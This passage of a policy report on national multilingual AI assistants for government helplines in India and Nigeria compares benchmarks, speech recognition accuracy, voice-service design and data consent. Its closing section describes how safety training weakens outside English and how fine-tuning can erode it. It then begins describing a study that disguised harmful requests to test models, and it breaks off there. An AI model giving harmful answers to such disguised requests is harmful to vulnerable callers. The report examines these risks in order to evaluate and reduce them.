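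A long guide to business registration might therefore fit in English but not in the local language. An exchange of 600 words, including a retrieved passage, would use 780 tokens in English and 1,800 in the local language. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, ten million such exchanges would cost $7,800 in English and $18,000 in the local language, a difference few governments would notice. Users might notice the delay, however, because the model writes one token at a time and a 100-word reply takes 300 steps instead of 130. Keeping the document library in English avoids some of the extra tokens, although the model then has to translate as it answers. A ministry can replace these assumed token counts with real figures in an afternoon by running the same leaflet, in each language, through each candidate model's tokeniser.

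### Missing words or missing facts

A model that gives a wrong answer in Yoruba may have learned the fact in English but fail to retrieve it in Yoruba, or it may never have learned the fact. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) is a test designed to distinguish these two causes. Native speakers at Obafemi Awolowo University wrote 100 questions in Nigerian languages about official population and health statistics, such as the national fertility rate, and then translated them into English. The researchers asked eight models the same questions about Nigeria, the UK and the US, in English, Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba.

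In English, the models averaged about 50% on questions about the UK and US but only 20% on questions about Nigeria. Switching from English to Yoruba lowered scores by 22 to 24 points for the UK and US but by 9 for Nigeria, which the models knew less about to begin with. Letting them answer in English when the question was in a Nigerian language changed the average by less than two points. Most of the failures on Nigeria therefore came from the models not knowing the facts.

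That result depends on the subject. In English questions about all 54 African countries, Claude Opus 5 scored 96% on culture and 98% on politics, but 26% on statistics. Afolabi and colleagues attribute the low statistics score to the fact that official statistics are public but mostly sit in tables inside PDF reports, while models learn mainly from prose. For everyday African culture, Afri-MCQA, an earlier benchmark they discuss, found language to be the bigger obstacle.

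Passport fees and application deadlines are probably more like those statistics than like culture, so more training in Hausa won't supply them and the assistant should retrieve them instead. It still needs language training to understand the question and explain the answer.

### How to run the test

Testing starts with a list of the languages, dialects and scripts that the intended users use, with a rough number of people for each. Official lists can miss major languages. Nigerian Pidgin is the most widely spoken language in Africa by the count Azime and colleagues use, but neither N-ATLAS nor GovGuide lists it. Many Indians type Hindi in Latin letters or mix it with English, so the test should include such messages. Awarri lists dialects and mixed languages among N-ATLAS's known weaknesses.

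Native speakers should then write the questions from scratch, because translation can damage a question without anyone noticing. When NVIDIA and AI4Bharat translated English benchmarks, one AI model translated them and another checked the result. Native speakers reviewed a fifth of the translations that passed and judged only 73.1% valid. In both Tamil and Urdu, they judged fewer than half valid. In one science question, "theory", "hypothesis" and "prediction" could all become the same everyday word, making several answer options identical. The released benchmarks include the reviewers' corrections, but nobody reviewed the other four-fifths of the translations, so perhaps a quarter of those are still faulty.

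The test questions should come from helpline records, service counters and website searches, with personal details removed. A good set would include questions from someone whose name is misspelt on a ration card and from someone asking about a scheme that doesn't exist. Exam scores may be a poor guide to how a model handles such tasks. Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model did well on the general-knowledge test MMLU but badly in *IndicDBBench* (2026), which measured how often models could turn a question into a correct database query. It succeeded 20.0% of the time in English and an average of 13.0% in five Indian languages, compared with 54.2% and 48.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini. That would matter to a department that wanted staff to search its records by asking questions.

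At least two native speakers should grade each answer, with separate marks for accuracy and language. In Awarri's own evaluation, people gave N-ATLAS an average of 3.87 out of 5 in Igbo and 2.69 in Yoruba. But in NaijaFacts it got 6% of the Igbo questions right and 8% of the Yoruba ones, so its higher rating in Igbo did not mean its Igbo answers were more accurate. The model also misdefines a word in Awarri's sample conversation. When a user asks in Hausa what *gwagwarmaya* means, it describes a way of learning through repetition and challenge. An official who cannot read Hausa would see several well-organised paragraphs and have no reason to suspect a mistake.

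The operator should publish a score for every language, because an average can hide a failure. If nine users in ten speak a language in which the assistant is right 90% of the time, and the tenth speaks one in which it is right 40% of the time, the average is still 85%. Open-weight models need particular care. *IndicIFEval* (2026), a test of following instructions in 14 Indian languages, found that the two best open-weight models scored as much as 18 percentage points lower in languages such as Odia and Sanskrit than in English, and that commercial models consistently had smaller drops. A ministry should set a minimum score in advance and withhold the assistant in any language that doesn't reach it.

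Finally, testers should put the same questions to the best foreign model available that month and give it the same documents to search. Without that comparison, a ministry may know that its assistant has improved but not whether citizens would get better answers elsewhere.

### How many questions are enough

Small tests give imprecise scores. For a model that gets a proportion *p* of *n* questions right, the usual 95% margin of error is:

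margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If a model answers 72% of 100 questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.72 × 0.28 / 100), or about 9 percentage points. The model's true score could be from 63% to 81%, and a rival that scores 78% might be no better. Reducing the margin to 3 points takes about 860 questions. If two people spend two minutes each on every answer, grading takes 57 hours per language for each model, which is affordable for a national programme.

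The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. In NaijaFacts, 81 of the 100 Nigerian questions come from one survey report, so a model that had learned that report's contents could answer most of the test. The uncertainty is therefore larger than the formula gives.

### The Seoul study

Supporters of national models often claim that a domestic model will understand the country best. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this claim at Seoul National University with ten models and six languages. The study used 100 (English) to 227 (Thai) questions per language, from sources such as citizenship tests, school exams and civil service exams, and ran each model five times.

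| Language | National or regional model | Its score | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | HyperClovaX | 71.72% | 87.59% |
| Thai | Typhoon-Llama3-8B | 45.82% | 72.69% |
| Norwegian | Nordic-Llama3-8B | 61.39% | 95.05% |
| French | Mistral-123B | 95.24% | 98.10% |
| Chinese | Qwen2-72B | 85.32% | 81.65% |

Only the Chinese model beat GPT-4o on its home country's questions, and its lead was small enough to be chance. The Korean model trailed GPT-4o by about 16 points, which is too much to be chance, since the margin of error for the difference between two such scores on 145 questions is about 9 points.

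Size explains some of this, since Typhoon has only 8 billion parameters and GPT-4o is presumably far larger. Comparing Typhoon with the plain Llama 3 8B, the model its developers fine-tuned, is more informative. Llama scored 47.14% in Thai, slightly more than Typhoon, and in Norwegian the plain Llama finished a point ahead of the Nordic version. So fine-tuning on local text brought no measurable gain in local knowledge, which is discouraging for Nigeria because N-ATLAS starts from the same base model. But HyperClovaX beat the large French and Chinese models by more than 14 points in Korean, so its developer's investment in Korean seems to have helped.

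The ten models averaged 77.33% in the home language and 64.95% in the others. A gap at least that large would appear about 11% of the time if there were no home advantage (p = 0.108). But with only ten home scores, the test could easily have missed a real advantage. The questions also weren't equally hard in every language.

Fifteen native speakers, two or three for each country, also graded written answers. The Korean graders gave GPT-4o 4.8 out of 5 for cultural fit and HyperClovaX 4.3, though they found HyperClovaX very slightly more fluent. Another Korean model, Exaone, advised wedding guests to wear traditional dress, which Korean guests don't normally do. All the graders had been to university, so they may not represent people who struggle to read an official form. Chae and colleagues also found that several national models were easy to manipulate into giving harmful answers.

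All ten models date from 2024, and the study covers no South Asian or African language. Newer tests fill some of that gap.

### Newer results for India

NVIDIA and AI4Bharat tested ten open-weight models on a wide range of tasks, including MILU 1.5, which uses questions from Indian exams, and IndiVibe, which rates replies in conversation. *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (Jain, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested models' knowledge of facts from Indian textbooks and exam guides. *VakyArth* (2026) measured whether models understand what a speaker implies. India's IT ministry has its own suite, *Inspect India Evals* (2026), which combines tests of knowledge, social bias and safety.

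| Test | Who ran it | Sarvam model | Google's open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILU 1.5 | NVIDIA and AI4Bharat | 105B: 84.4 | Gemma 4 31B: 87.6 |
| IndiVibe, usefulness | NVIDIA and AI4Bharat | 105B: 83.0 | Gemma 4 31B: 77.6 |
| IndicQuest v2, Hindi | Jain and colleagues | 30B: 38.6% | Gemma 4 31B: 66.9% |
| Implied meaning, multiple choice | *VakyArth* | 105B: 0.77 | Gemma 4 31B: 0.86 |
| Government composite index | IT ministry | Sarvam-M 24B: 80% | Gemma 2 27B: 80% |

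Gemma, a general model less than a third the size of Sarvam's larger one, wins most of these comparisons. In IndicQuest, it scored higher than Sarvam 30B in English and all nine Indian languages tested. Sarvam 30B should be cheaper to run than Gemma because it uses only some of its parameters for each token, but that hardly justifies a 28-point gap in Hindi.

Sarvam-105B does best in conversation. Besides leading on usefulness, it scored higher than Gemma for using the right language and script. It also scored much higher on translation from English into Indian languages (81.5 to 58.7), though Gemma did better on the other translation tests. These strengths may matter more than recall of exam answers in a national assistant that retrieves its facts from official documents. Sarvam-105B could then be a reasonable choice for a citizens' helpline even though Gemma has more knowledge of India,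 and a test with real service questions would settle whether it is.

None of these testers is entirely neutral. NVIDIA's own Nemotron model scored highest on MILU, with 90.1. A Google model graded the IndiVibe replies, which makes Sarvam's win over Google's Gemma more convincing. In IndicQuest, an older Gemma model graded Gemma 4, but Gemma 4 also beat Sarvam in English when Jain and colleagues checked only whether the correct words appeared in the answer. They used machine translation for the Indian-language questions, so some of the errors on those questions may come from the translation.

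The ministry's test deserves the most caution, because the ministry funds Sarvam and compared Sarvam's model with only four others, all open and of modest size, including an old version of Gemma. Sarvam-M did beat larger models on Indian cultural knowledge, but *Rethinking Indic AI from a Lens of Cultural Heritage Preservation* (2026) notes that Sarvam built it on Mistral-Small, a French model. That result is therefore better evidence for adapting a foreign model than for training one from scratch.

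Developers also choose which results to publish. Sarvam reports IndiVibe and MILU results for its 30B model but only IndiVibe results for the 105B, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026). IndiVibe is the test on which the 105B beats Gemma. BharatGen's Param2 is harder to judge because the comparison by NVIDIA and AI4Bharat leaves it out, and some of the people behind IndicParam, a benchmark that does cover it, work at BharatGen. A funder could fix this by making the subsidy conditional on the developer publishing results from a common set of tests run by someone else.

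### Newer results for Nigeria

NaijaFacts gives the clearest independent results for N-ATLAS. The scores are percentages of questions about Nigeria answered correctly.

| Model | English | Pidgin | Hausa | Igbo | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 28 | 26 | 29 | 31 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28 | 26 | 21 | 25 | 24 |
| Qwen3 235B | 18 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 17 | 14 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
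| N-ATLAS 8B | 15 | 11 | 12 | 6 | 8 |

N-ATLAS averaged 9.2% in the four Nigerian languages, about a third of GPT-5.6's 27.0%. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that adapting a model to Nigerian languages doesn't supply Nigerian facts. That seems right, but N-ATLAS did as well as the Chinese Qwen3, which is about 29 times larger, and better than Mistral Large 3, which is larger still, so fine-tuning may have helped. Nigeria's ministry could check this at almost no cost by giving the same questions to Llama 3 8B without the fine-tuning, which the study didn't include.

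Several of the researchers work for Amazon Web Services, which sells access to the foreign models in the test. Claude Opus 5 graded all the answers, including its own, but answers can be as short as a single number, which leaves a biased grader little room to change the result. The bigger limitation is that few citizens ask a chatbot for the fertility rate, so these scores are weak evidence of how well N-ATLAS would explain a passport form.

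Current evidence gives no good reason to expect a model to serve citizens best just because it is domestic. Sarvam has strengths in conversation, and N-ATLAS performs respectably for its size, but a Nigerian who wants facts in Igbo would do much better with GPT-5.6, and would still get a wrong answer about two-thirds of the time.

### Collecting the missing language data

Better models need text and speech that nobody has yet put online. Bhashini, India's language platform, collects some through Bhasha Daan ("language donation"), a website where volunteers record sentences, translate them and check each other's work. Appealing for volunteers is cheap, but it mostly reaches people who are already online and can read the sentences. Bhashini has also paid for field recordings, which can reach people the website misses. A field team can ask a farmer to talk about a crop loan in their home dialect,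 then pay another local speaker to transcribe the recording.

In Nigeria, Awarri thanks contributors from all six of the country's geopolitical zones, who supplied data through a platform called Langeasy. It says all the training data was publicly available or government-approved. Government approval isn't the same as a contributor's consent, and the model's documentation includes no terms for consent or pay. Those terms matter because Awarri and the ministry can charge for commercial licences to the model.

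It is reasonable to ask people to donate recordings without pay if the resource stays free for everyone. A company that will sell what it makes from the recordings should pay the speakers. Transcribers and graders should be paid in either case. Low pay can also lower the quality of the work. Chae and colleagues offered graders a coupon worth 10,000 won, about US$7, for completing two surveys, and nothing for completing only part of them. They described recruiting native speakers as one of the hardest parts of the study.

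Consent should be in the contributor's own language, and spoken if the person doesn't read. It should cover who will keep the recording, whether companies may use it, whether anyone may imitate the voice, and how to withdraw. The deadline for withdrawing has to be clear, because deleting a recording after training doesn't remove what the model learned from it.

Even a generous programme will leave most languages out. *Ibom NLP* (2025) adds translated text for Ibibio, Efik, Anaang and Oro, four Nigerian languages that N-ATLAS lacks, but warns that its results may not carry over to other languages. Azime and colleagues judged that only 58 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages had enough support to be considered for safety tests. Bhojpuri, which has about 50 million speakers, is not among India's 22 official languages.

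Synthetic text helps least with the languages that need it most, because a model must be competent in a language before it can translate into it. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat could use one general model for 12 of the better-supported languages, but Santali and Manipuri each needed a special process. Pidgin is an exception because it derives from English. The models in NaijaFacts scored less than 3 points lower in Pidgin than in English, so Nigeria could probably add Pidgin to GovGuide with little more than a good test.

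For other languages, the assistant should say that it can't help and pass the person to someone who can. The operator also needs to watch for people who begin in Igbo, get a poor answer and switch to English. These switches make demand for Igbo look low in the usage figures, and a ministry could drop the language because its assistant handled it badly.

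## Serving people who speak rather than read

Typed test questions check a voice-first assistant's language model, but not the speech recognition before it or the text-to-speech after it. Voice also matters to some people who can read. Many Nigerians speak their own languages and Pidgin fluently but can't write them, as Awarri's lead engineer, Sunday Afariogun, explained in TechCabal's *Nigeria wants an AI that speaks like its people* (2025).

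### One question, start to finish

Collis, Kinyua and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers*, describe five farming advice services that the Gates Foundation funded in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. In their example, a bean farmer in Embu County, Kenya, rings one of these services and asks in Swahili when she should plant. Her question goes through these steps:

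1. Software cleans up the recording, for example by cutting out silences.
2. A speech recogniser turns it into Swahili text.
3. A translation model turns the text into English, because the rest of the system works mostly in English.
4. The system classifies the question as one about beans and weather, fetches a forecast and searches a library of farming documents.
5. A language model writes an answer from the forecast and the documents.
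6. The translation model turns the answer into Swahili, and a speech synthesiser reads it aloud.

She hears the answer between five and eight seconds later.

Modest failure rates at each stage add up. Suppose the recogniser succeeds on 90% of questions, the language model on 90% and the synthesiser on 95%. If their errors are independent, the share of callers who get a good answer is:

0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

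Adding translation in both directions, at 95% each way, lowers this to 69%. But the errors probably aren't independent. Without translation, the overall figure could range from 75%, if the stages never fail on the same question, to 90%, if they always do. The 90% case has fewer failures overall, but they could fall repeatedly on the same people, perhaps those with a strong dialect and a bad phone line.

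### What word error rate measures

Developers usually judge a speech recogniser by its word error rate, which compares its transcript with one made by a person:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the recogniser substituted, D the number it dropped, I the number it added and N the number of words spoken. The rate can exceed 100% if the recogniser adds enough words.

Suppose a farmer asks, "My tank holds fifteen litres, how much pesticide goes in?" and the recogniser writes "fifty" instead of "fifteen". One word in ten is wrong, so the word error rate is 10%. At a label rate of 2 ml per litre, the assistant will recommend 100 ml instead of 30 ml, more than three times the correct dose. If the recogniser had dropped "goes" instead, the word error rate would still be 10%, but the answer would be right. One wrong word can also send a caller to the wrong benefit scheme.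 In India, for example, PM-Kisan pays farmers income support, while PM-KUSUM subsidises solar pumps.

A word error rate also understates how often a recogniser will mishear some part of a caller's question. If errors were independent, a recogniser with a 5% word error rate would get every word of a ten-word question right 60% of the time. That falls to 35% at an error rate of 10%, and to 6% at 25%. Real errors tend to cluster and many are harmless, so more questions are understood than these figures suggest, but the error rate alone isn't enough to work out how many.

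Mixed speech makes the average especially misleading. *Sometin Beta Pass Notin* (Ogun, 2026) reports that Nigerians typically say dates, measurements and other numbers in English even when the rest of the conversation is in another language. The dose may therefore be the only English in a Hausa question about medicine. In an example from *AfriSwitch* (Ashungafac, Awobade and Olatunji, 2026), a Swahili-speaking builder talked about "plaster work", and one recogniser transcribed much of the Swahili but left out every mention of the plaster. These omissions barely affect an average over hours of speech, but an assistant relying on the transcript could not have told what work the builder meant.

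A ministry should therefore ask for both the word error rate and a second score, the share of questions in which the recogniser got every key fact right. Key facts include numbers, dates, places, crops, medicines, scheme names and words such as "not". A native speaker can mark these facts in a few hundred recordings within a few days.

### Results for Indian languages

Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues (2026), in *Voice of India*, tested 14 recognisers on unscripted conversations between pairs of people, with 36,691 speakers and 15 languages in all. Indian languages often allow several spellings of a word, so the test accepts any valid one. These are the word error rates, in per cent, of three of the better systems:

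| Language | Sarvam Audio | Gemini 3 Pro | IndicConformer (open source) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 5.0 | 6.0 | 8.2 |
| Bengali | 6.1 | 8.5 | 10.7 |
| Tamil | 14.2 | 15.7 | 19.9 |
| Malayalam | 18.9 | 21.7 | 26.0 |
| Bhojpuri | 20.9 | 18.4 | 35.4 |
| Maithili | 24.8 | 25.6 | 24.7 |

Sarvam does better here than it did on most tests of factual knowledge, and its Hindi result is good. But its error rates for Bhojpuri and Maithili are four to five times its Hindi rate, and many people speak those languages in Bihar, where several of the farming pilots ran. Real calls could be easier or harder than the test, because the researchers favoured recordings with rare words but removed those with the worst sound.

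An average for one language can hide differences nearly as large. *Vimarsha* (Bhogale, Anand and colleagues, 2026) covered all 22 of India's officially recognised languages with recordings that field workers made in 356 districts. IndicConformer, the most accurate system tested, had an error rate for Kannada of 18.2% in Hassan, in southern Karnataka, and 54.9% in Koppal, in the north of the same state. The researchers suspect that contact with Urdu and Marathi has changed northern Kannada. Error rates can also be high for migrants. In *Voice of India*, they reached 55–65% for Chhattisgarhi speakers living in Tamil Nadu.

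Speech recognisers did 3–4% better on women's speech than on men's. Differences by schooling are a greater worry for a service aimed at people who can't read. In *Vimarsha*, Gemini 3 Pro's error rate was over five percentage points higher for speakers with no schooling than for graduates. The other leading systems showed little gap, so a ministry can avoid most of this problem by testing for it before choosing a supplier.

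Background noise causes more errors than any of these personal differences. *Vimarsha* also tested clips from internet videos in which the speech was typically about 12 times as powerful as the noise, compared with over 7,000 times in the field recordings. The best systems' average error rates rose from roughly 10–15% to 27–34%, and the rate for OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe rose from 35.8% to 89.0%. Many of the clips were chosen because recognisers disagreed about them, so error rates should be lower for an ordinary call from a market. Some failures were specific to one product. A ringing telephone pushed the error rate of Saaras, another Sarvam recogniser, above 80%, while others stayed below 30%.

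Every system has trouble with hesitant callers. IndicConformer got about two-thirds of the words wrong in very slow speech, and people may well speak that way the first time they talk to a machine. Very short utterances were also hard to recognise, which is a problem for an assistant that asks callers to answer "yes" or "no".

### Results for Nigerian languages

Nigeria's N-ATLAS speech models have had much less outside testing. The documentation for the Hausa model, NCAIR's *Hausa ASR*, gives no error rate. It lists government services among the recommended uses, but warns of lower accuracy with some dialects, poor sound and speech that mixes Hausa with English. If speakers usually say numbers in English, this mixing will affect a large share of questions about fees and doses. The documentation also recommends audio with 16,000 samples a second, whereas a traditional phone line carries 8,000.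 The ministry would have to test the model on real phone calls before using it for a helpline.

In *From Speech to Text Corpora* (2026), Adjovi, Olufemi and colleagues ran this model on Hausa YouTube videos and had native speakers rate 50 of the transcripts. The average rating was 57.4 out of 100, and 60% of the transcripts met the researchers' standard for acceptable quality. With only 50 transcripts, the margin of error on that 60% is about 14 percentage points. The videos included songs, which a helpline would not need to transcribe, but also news broadcasts, which are probably easier to transcribe than a caller on a cheap phone.

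The next table gives word error rates, in per cent, for Ogun's own recogniser, tested mainly on people reading sentences aloud, and for two systems that Ashungafac and colleagues tested on mixed-language speech from videos and podcasts.

| Language | Ogun's model, read speech | Sahara V2.5, mixed speech | Gemini 3.6, mixed speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 24.4 | 31.8 | 45.4 |
| Igbo | 33.9 | 46.9 | 75.9 |
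| Yoruba | 39.9 | 45.5 | 77.3 |
| Pidgin | 12.9 | 32.8 | 38.8 |

These numbers are poor, and the mixed-speech figures somewhat overstate accuracy because the testers told each system the main language of every recording. In Igbo and Yoruba, even the better system got nearly half the words wrong. Some of those errors were in tone marks, which many other tests ignore. The marks carry meaning, since the Igbo word *akwa* can mean cry, bed, cloth or egg depending on its tones, but a language model can often work out the right meaning from the rest of the sentence.

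Sahara's lead suggests that training on African speech matters more than a system's size or the number of languages it supports. But all three researchers who ran the comparison work for Intron, which makes Sahara, so someone else should repeat it. AfriSwitch is public and contains five hours each of Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. Nigeria's ministry could test the N-ATLAS recognisers on it in a day or two, and the results would be more useful than anything it has published about them.

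Suppliers can quote much lower error rates. *HausaNLP* (2025) cites a 2024 model with a Hausa word error rate of only 4.23%, but that model's developers used Mozilla Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings that is much tidier than ordinary conversation. Such a rate is a poor guide to how well a model will work over the phone. English speakers can't assume good results either. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) cites a 2022 audit of speakers born in 171 countries, in which those from sub-Saharan Africa had the highest error rates. Ogun's model did reduce the error rate for Nigerian English to 19.4%, from 25.3% for the general English recogniser he started with.

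### Models that take speech directly

Newer audio language models can process a recording without a separate speech recogniser, and some can also reply in speech. In principle, these models could avoid the errors that build up from one stage to the next, and detect hesitation or distress that a transcript leaves out.

The evidence so far suggests that speech recognisers and audio language models are about equally accurate. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Okocha and Grant, 2026) compared six recognisers with five audio models on 2,000 recordings that mixed English and Yoruba. The best recogniser had a word error rate of 66.1% and the best audio model 66.2%. The audio model did better around the points where speakers changed language, but it has about 12 times as many parameters, so it should cost more to run. Three of the other audio models had rates above 100% because they translated, repeated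 themselves or added text. One copied its own instructions into about a third of its transcripts, and rewording the instructions almost stopped this. The eight systems that transcribed faithfully all got at least 96% of the Yoruba words wrong, so neither design would be usable for Yoruba without better training.

The Indian tests gave mixed results. Sarvam Audio, an audio language model, did best in *Voice of India*, while IndicConformer, a conventional recogniser, did best in *Vimarsha*. All of these tests measured transcription, so they don't show how well an audio model would do if it answered a question without transcribing it first.

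Collis and colleagues expect direct models to reduce delay by merging the stages. The pilots have already saved time by hosting their software in the country and cutting silences before speech recognition.

The chain is much easier to audit, because it leaves a transcript, a translation and a written answer to compare with the recording. A direct model may leave only recordings of the question and the answer. The operator can transcribe them afterwards with another program, but the transcripts won't show how the direct model interpreted the question. The chain is the better default for now for a national assistant, whose operator has to explain its mistakes. Where a direct model clearly does better in a language, the operator could use it and have it write out each question before answering.

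### When the answer comes back as speech

Speech synthesis gets less attention than recognition, partly because it has no equally simple score. According to *NaijaS2ST* (2026), missing tone marks often make synthesised Yoruba worse. A language model that writes Yoruba without the marks can therefore give an answer that looks fine to an official checking the text but sounds wrong on the phone.

Wording also affects how well spoken answers work. In trials of a voice service in Telugu and Tamil, farmers said even correct answers felt unnatural because the sentences didn't match the way they spoke (IFPRI, *Generative AI-powered voice technology in agricultural advisory services*, 2026). The developers fine-tuned their models on conversations they had recorded between scientists and farmers. A simple acceptance test is to play answers over a phone to people who haven't seen the text and ask them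 to repeat the amount, the date and the name of the office.

### Who uses voice services, and whether they help

India's Kisan e-Mitra is probably the closest thing to a national voice assistant for benefit claimants. It answers farmers' questions about PM-Kisan in 11 languages, using Bhashini for language support. According to Apolitical, a network for public servants, official figures showed that it handled over 20,000 queries a day in April 2025. In December a minister told parliament that it handled over 8,000 a day (TelecomTalk's *Indian Government Deploys AI Technologies to Boost Farm Productivity and Support Farmers*). Use may have fallen, or it may vary with the scheme's payments.

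Wadhwani AI's *AI grievance redressal for PM-Kisan beneficiaries nationwide* reports over three million grievances resolved for more than 290,000 farmers, but neither number shows whether anyone got the right answer. It seems unlikely that farmers had an average of about ten separate problems each with one scheme, so a "resolved grievance" may often just be a question that received a reply. A better measure would be how many callers with a missing payment later received it, which the government should be able to work out from its payment records.

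FarmerChat, from the non-profit organisation Digital Green, takes questions by voice, text or photograph. Devex reports that it has passed one million downloads and ten million queries. 60 Decibels' *Smallholder farmers are following AI recommendations*, a survey of 450 Kenyan users run with Digital Green, found that two-thirds said they had acted on an answer. Four-fifths of those described something that at least partly matched the advice in the app's records, so roughly half of those surveyed reported doing something close to what FarmerChat recommended. 99% considered the advice trustworthy, but that isn't evidence that it was correct. Farmers with that much trust in the advice were unlikely to notice if it was sometimes wrong.

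The same firm surveyed more than 800 farmers who used the Kenyan and Bihari pilots. They were more satisfied than users of most digital farm services, but a third didn't find the information easy to understand, more often those with less education. Nearly a third of respondents had a university or other higher qualification, so the results probably overstate how well the services work for people who can't read. Half of the farmers who hadn't used the advice said they lacked the money or supplies to do so, which better speech recognition won't change.

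The best evidence that voice advice changes outcomes comes from a simpler system. *The impact of digital agricultural extension service* (2025) reports a trial that randomised access to a digital advice service among 13,675 rice farmers in eastern India. Farmers with access knew more, followed more of the recommended practices, harvested slightly more rice and were much less likely to lose a crop. The benefits were mostly in areas hit by certain kinds of weather. The service appears to be Ama Krushi, in the state of Odisha. Devex's *Customized digital advice can help farmers adapt and thrive* describes Ama Krushi as weekly voice messages plus a hotline for guidance from local agronomists. It cost $0.70 per farmer a year when it had 1.4 million users and now costs $0.15 with close to seven million, so the total has stayed at about $1 million a year.

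That result is evidence for timely advice by phone, but not for AI-generated answers. Experts can check one message about heavy rain before it goes to a million people, which they can't do with a million separate answers. Such messages are also cheap, and they set a high standard against which a ministry can compare its assistant.

Trials of AI advice itself are still running. Abate et al. (2025) plan to follow about 3,000 households in 600 Kenyan villages, half of which get help installing FarmerChat. Their trial, *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*, is due to end in March 2027. A similar trial in 317 Ethiopian villages, *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia*, runs until the end of 2027. Because the Kenyan trial tests an app, it won't show how well a phone line works for people without smartphones.

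Nearly all of this evidence concerns farming, and it may not apply to health or pensions. Rural 21 reports from tests in India and Kenya that farmers trust FarmerChat more when its advice fits their practical experience. Someone asking whether a medicine is safe in pregnancy, or why a pension application failed, usually has no experience to compare the answer with.

### What a listener can't check

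A person reading an answer can skim it for the part that matters, open the source, compare the answer with another and notice the small-print warning that AI makes mistakes. A caller who can't read hears the answer once, from start to finish, and has no copy to show an official or a relative afterwards. Playing a warning first delays the answer, and many callers hang up before hearing one at the end.

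Memory is a weak substitute for a written record. In the FarmerChat survey, 96% of farmers remembered at least one of their last three questions, but a fifth of those who had acted described an action that didn't match the advice. Some may have sensibly adapted the advice and others forgotten it. If a crop then fails, neither the farmer nor the operator can tell from memory alone whether the assistant was wrong.

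So the operator has to do some of the checking that a reader would do. It should have native speakers listen to a random sample of calls every month, including calls that ended without a complaint, and count the errors in key facts. It should also watch for callers who repeat a question or hang up during the pause before the answer.

### Design choices and the evidence for them

Reading back the key facts is the simplest protection. Before answering, the assistant would say, "You have a fifteen-litre tank, one five. Press 1 if that's right." If the recogniser got the number wrong in 10 calls out of 100 and callers caught eight of those errors, two would remain, and each call would take a few seconds longer. These figures are illustrative, but there is evidence for using the keypad. In *Voice of India*, Amazon's recogniser had an error rate of 18.7% on utterances under two seconds, compared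 with 10.5% on those over five, so a spoken "yes" is among the harder things to recognise. Reading back a question can't catch an error in the document library.

The assistant also has to say its sources aloud, and briefly, as in "This fee is from the passport office's list of 1 October." The caller then knows which office to ask and how old the information is. If the assistant finds no official source, it should either say so before answering or decline to answer.

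A reference number lets a caller come back to the same conversation. The number should be short, and the assistant should offer to text it to the caller with the answer, since a relative or an official can read the message aloud later. India's Kisan Sarathi service stores each farmer's query history and lets its experts see it, according to PIB, so callers don't have to remember everything.

The evidence for transferring callers to a person is somewhat better. In *Pezego-HITL* (2026), 36 Ghanaian farmers strongly agreed that they trusted AI-drafted advice more when they knew an agricultural officer had checked it. The survey was small and measured trust rather than accuracy, but the Odisha service that improved harvests also gave farmers access to agronomists. Staff are the main expense. If 5% of 8,000 daily callers need a ten-minute conversation, that is about 67 hours of calls a day, or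 11 staff who each spend six hours on the phone. India has fewer than one agricultural adviser for every 750 farmers, so moving existing advisers to the phones would leave gaps elsewhere. Calls about poisoning, medicines or stopped benefits should go to a person first.

An ordinary phone line reaches people who have no smartphone or data plan. Most of the pilots that Collis and colleagues describe combined a phone line with WhatsApp or an app, which can also show pictures. Poor network coverage was the main difficulty for the farmers in the Ghanaian survey, so some users need a service that works without a connection. The N-ATLAS Hausa speech recogniser has 244 million parameters and takes up about half a gigabyte, small enough for a field officer's phone. The phone could also store recorded answers to common questions, though someone would have to replace them whenever a fee changed.

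Shared phones make some of these protections risky. A text message about a pregnancy or a benefit payment may reach a husband, an employer or a neighbour first. The assistant shouldn't treat a phone number as proof of identity or read out personal details to whoever answers. It should ask before sending any text and offer to send only the reference number.

The assistant also has to ask callers for spoken consent, as collectors of language data do, but more briefly. In two or three short sentences, it should say whether it records the call, who may listen and how to have the recording deleted. It should ask separately for permission to use the recording for training, with a separate key to press, and people who refuse should still get an answer to their question. On a shared phone, the assistant has to ask on every call, since the next caller may be someone else. If many callers hang up during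 the consent message, the operator should find out whether it is too long or callers don't like what it says.

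## Testing safety in every language served

An assistant can give the right passport fee in clear Hausa and still be unsafe to offer in Hausa. If a caller says in English that she wants to die, a good model will usually respond with care and suggest a helpline. In Hausa or Telugu, the same model may miss what she means or give advice that makes things worse. English test results are a poor guide to both safety and accuracy in other languages, so a ministry has to test both in each language.

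### Why safety weakens outside English

A base model will continue almost any text, including instructions for a crime. Developers make it safer by training it further on harmful requests paired with suitable replies, and most of those examples are in English. *IndicGuard* (2026), which describes a safety filter for Indian languages, adds that most large safety datasets follow Western ideas of what counts as harm. Some of the safety training carries over to other languages, but less reliably to those the model understands poorly. The training may also include few examples of caste abuse or forged Aadhaar cards in any language.

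Filters and automatic graders are often language models too, and they can have the same gaps. A model might write a harmful answer in Telugu, the filter might let it through, and the grader might mark it as fine, so the test would miss the problem.

Fine-tuning can also undo safety training, because it changes the same parameters. If a developer fine-tunes a model on 200,000 Hausa examples and the model complies in every one, the developer may unintentionally make it more likely to comply with requests in general, including harmful ones.

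### The Seoul safety results

Besides testing cultural knowledge, Chae and colleagues measured how often nine models gave harmful answers. They started with ten harmful requests, two each on crime, exploitation, hate speech, self-harm and sensitive history. They put each request to the models plainly and then in 75 disguised versions.

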